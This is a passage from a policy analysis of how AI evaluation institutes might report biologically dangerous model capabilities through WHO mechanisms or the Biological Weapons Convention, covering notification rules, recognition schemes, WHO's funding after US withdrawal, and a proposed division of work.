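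That rule is stricter than the present one. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and the present rule of "any two" leads to a notification in 11 of them. The present rule makes sense for outbreaks, where people die if a warning comes late. The stricter rule would lead to a notification in only three, so health ministries would receive fewer notifications about models that provide little information beyond what is in a textbook.

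The summary would have to leave out the method, because a secret shared with 196 parties would probably not stay secret for long.

Amending the definition of an event would create a legal duty rather than a promise. WHO's assembly of member states can adopt an amendment by majority vote, and it then binds every party that doesn't reject it in time, without ratification. But the last set of amendments took about 18 months to negotiate and took effect more than 15 months after adoption. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, noted that the United States and a few other countries rejected them.

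### Recognising an institute

WHO also has several ways to recognise outside organisations or their work. Only the middle column of this table describes something that exists.

| Scheme | What WHO does now | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborating centres | Designates an institution to carry out an agreed work plan, usually for four years | An AI institute advises WHO on models and health risks |
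| Prequalification | Checks medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests, and some laboratories that test medicines | WHO lists evaluators whose biology tests it has checked |
| WHO-listed authorities | Assesses national drug regulators so that other countries can rely on their work | WHO lists institutes whose findings health ministries can rely on |
| Laboratory networks | Coordinates laboratories that share samples and methods | Institutes share test models and compare results |

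The easiest of these options for an institute would be to become a collaborating centre. WHO has more than 800 of them, and the Regulations already let countries use them to analyse samples. An institution normally needs two years of joint work with WHO first, and the title brings no regular funding. The title would give an institute a formal relationship with WHO, but it wouldn't show that the institute can find a hidden ability in a model, because WHO doesn't set its centres an examination like the OPCW's.

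Prequalification and listing involve a real assessment, but WHO would have to judge the evaluators' work. WHO has staff who can inspect a vaccine factory, but it has no known team that could tell a good AI evaluation from a bad one. It could hire outside examiners, but the obvious candidates are the same institutes and evaluators that would be applying.

One part of prequalification would be worth copying anyway. If a manufacturer agrees, WHO shares its confidential assessment of a medicine with regulators in participating countries. The regulators promise to keep the assessment confidential and aim to decide on the medicine within 90 days. This gives a small regulator a full expert report instead of just a pass. An institute could share its assessment of a model in the same way with health ministries considering the model for use in hospitals.

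A manufacturer agrees because it wants to sell the medicine, but the developer of a model that did badly in testing has little reason to agree. The Regulations have the same weakness. During an international emergency, WHO must give a government a manufacturer's file on a relevant medicine or vaccine within 30 days of a request, but only if the manufacturer consents.

The influenza network, which dates from 1952, is the best example of a system that poorer countries can join without a large laboratory. National centres in more than 120 countries do the routine work and send unusual viruses to a few specialist centres, and WHO sends laboratories samples with known contents to check their work. Similarly, an institute in Nairobi could test an open-weight model in Kiswahili and pass a worrying result to a larger institute in Singapore. But influenza centres can compare the same viruses, while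 most AI institutes have no access to the strongest closed models.

### What WHO has done about AI and biosecurity

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) offers governments and scientists principles and practical tools for reducing biological risks. It covers dual-use research, which has a peaceful purpose but could also help someone cause harm. The framework is voluntary and contains no procedure for testing an AI model.

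An expert group advises WHO on this work. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, its 20 members serve as individuals, declare their interests and may not take instructions from any government. They include people from Johns Hopkins and Tianjin University, whose biosecurity centres both endorsed INHR's recommendations on AI and biology. The group's remit covers technologies related to the life sciences, and AI was among the subjects in which WHO sought expertise.

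The group can also advise on a reporting mechanism for biological risks, if WHO asks. This is the most direct opportunity for an institute, because WHO could ask the group how to receive and protect a report about a dangerous model. WHO has not announced such a request, and neither governments nor developers would have to follow the group's advice.

WHO's recent work on biosecurity mentions AI, but mostly as background. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports on a September 2025 meeting with scientific publishers, where participants discussed AI as one of the difficulties in handling risky papers. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, about a trial in Uganda, mentions the benefits and risks of combining AI with biotechnology.

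WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research*, published in February 2026, explains how governments, laboratories and publishers can use the 2022 guidance. It doesn't mention AI. It suggests that teaching the guidance in military academies and staff colleges could support the Biological Weapons Convention. It also acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, which makes it harder to judge AI models.

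WHO's largest recent step on AI was a report, announced in September 2026, on how ethics committees should review health research that uses AI (WHO, 2026). That is a different problem from testing models before release. Since 2020, WHO has had a foresight team that helps countries prepare for new technologies. The team could use an institute's findings but doesn't produce its own.

WHO's members are negotiating a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, as an annex to the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in 2025. In a letter published by IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, scientists warned that AI was outpacing existing biosecurity rules and that the draft annex's general references to other laws were inadequate. Biological AI models learn from genetic sequences, so an institute could advise the negotiators on which sequences need tighter access controls.

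### American withdrawal and a smaller budget

The US Department of Health and Human Services announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (22 January 2026) that the United States had left WHO. It blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19 and political influence from member states. WHO says its governing bodies have yet to consider the US notice of withdrawal.

The disagreement is partly about money. When the United States joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after giving a year's notice and paying what it owed. *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, published by CIDRAP, a research centre in Minnesota, puts the debt at $278 million. The State Department said the United States would not pay before leaving. In May 2026, Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported that members had agreed to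 suspend the American vote, which the United States says it no longer wants, from May 2027 if the dues were still unpaid.

The departure has left WHO much poorer, since the United States used to provide about a fifth of its operating budget. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, compiles figures from Reuters and a South Korean newspaper. WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and reduced the number of departments at its headquarters from 76 to 34. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and has since lost 2,371 of them, or about a quarter. But members agreed in 2025 to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

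China now pays the largest compulsory contribution to WHO, though The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that its voluntary donations were low in 2025. China has also promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that nobody could find a record of any payment after 17 months. A Chinese official is a candidate to lead WHO.

Contributions don't buy a country access to confidential notices, and WHO's staff are supposed to be independent of governments. That is unlikely to reassure American officials, and a British institute that told WHO about a weakness in an American model could lose its access. For the next few years, a link with WHO would probably work best for open-weight models and academic biological tools.

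### WHO or the Biological Weapons Convention?

| | WHO | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Protecting health, whatever caused the disease; no authority over AI developers | Banning biological weapons; no explicit rules on AI models |
| Membership | 194 members by WHO's count, including the United States | Almost 190 states, including the United States |
| Secrecy | An established channel for confidential health alerts | No comparable alert system |
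| Speed in an emergency | Focal points on duty day and night, with deadlines of 24 and 48 hours | Consultations between governments, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| Changing the rules | A majority can adopt amendments, and countries may reject them | Members normally need consensus |

WHO is clearly better than the Convention at sending a quick warning. A government can't veto an emergency declaration, because WHO's Director-General can make the final decision if the two still disagree after 48 hours. WHO also includes some countries that have not joined the Convention, such as Israel, which has an AI institute.

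WHO's advantage on secrecy is smaller than it appears in the table. Its confidential notices mostly contain facts about outbreaks, which usually become public within days or weeks, while a serious threat model might have to stay secret for years. WHO has some experience with sensitive sites, since its teams have inspected the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that hold the last declared smallpox stocks. But those inspections check whether a known virus is handled safely, which is very different from receiving intelligence about a secret programme.

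If the finding concerns weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention has a better mandate than the WHO. However, The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that on 7 December Guterres was still urging the Convention's members to strengthen it.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, a paper on how to organise international work on AI and biology, recommended starting with an independent body instead of taking either route. It said that the UN's aviation agency takes about two years on average to develop a standard, and that governments were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI. But it acknowledged that an independent body may have limited reach without official ties.

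Those ties matter a great deal to poorer countries. One participant in NTI's forum said that a country needs years of investment to benefit from AI but faces the risks even without investing. A health ministry in Laos has no contract with a developer and probably no contacts at the British institute, but it has a seat at WHO. It may also trust a warning from WHO more than one from a government that is trying to sell it a rival model.

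### Dividing the work

An institute could work with more than one international partner. It could test models, ask WHO about the consequences for health, and leave suspected weapons work to the Convention's members. Nobody has agreed to this arrangement, but parts of it already exist.

In Plover's case, the institute would give WHO a summary that named the family of viruses. WHO could then advise ministries on which vaccines to stockpile and which diagnostic tests might fail, without knowing Plover's name. If the summary was too vague, one or two vetted virologists from WHO's collaborating centres could read the details at the institute and help write the advice.

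Evidence that somebody was using Plover to make a weapon would go instead to the institute's own government, which could raise the matter with other members of the Convention or take it to the Security Council. WHO has good reason to stay out of any accusation, because health ministries would tell it less about outbreaks if they thought it was also looking for weapons programmes. It can still lend medical experts to a UN investigation, as it did in Syria, and has had an agreement with the UN about such help since 2011.

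The handover to other organisations is the weakest point. If a health notification falls partly within the remit of another international organisation, the Regulations require WHO to tell that organisation immediately, and they name the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example. WHO could refer a suspected chemical attack to the OPCW, but it has no comparable organisation to call about biological weapons. Governments would have to settle beforehand which national contact points should receive the information, and whether WHO may send it if the suspect is a WHO member.
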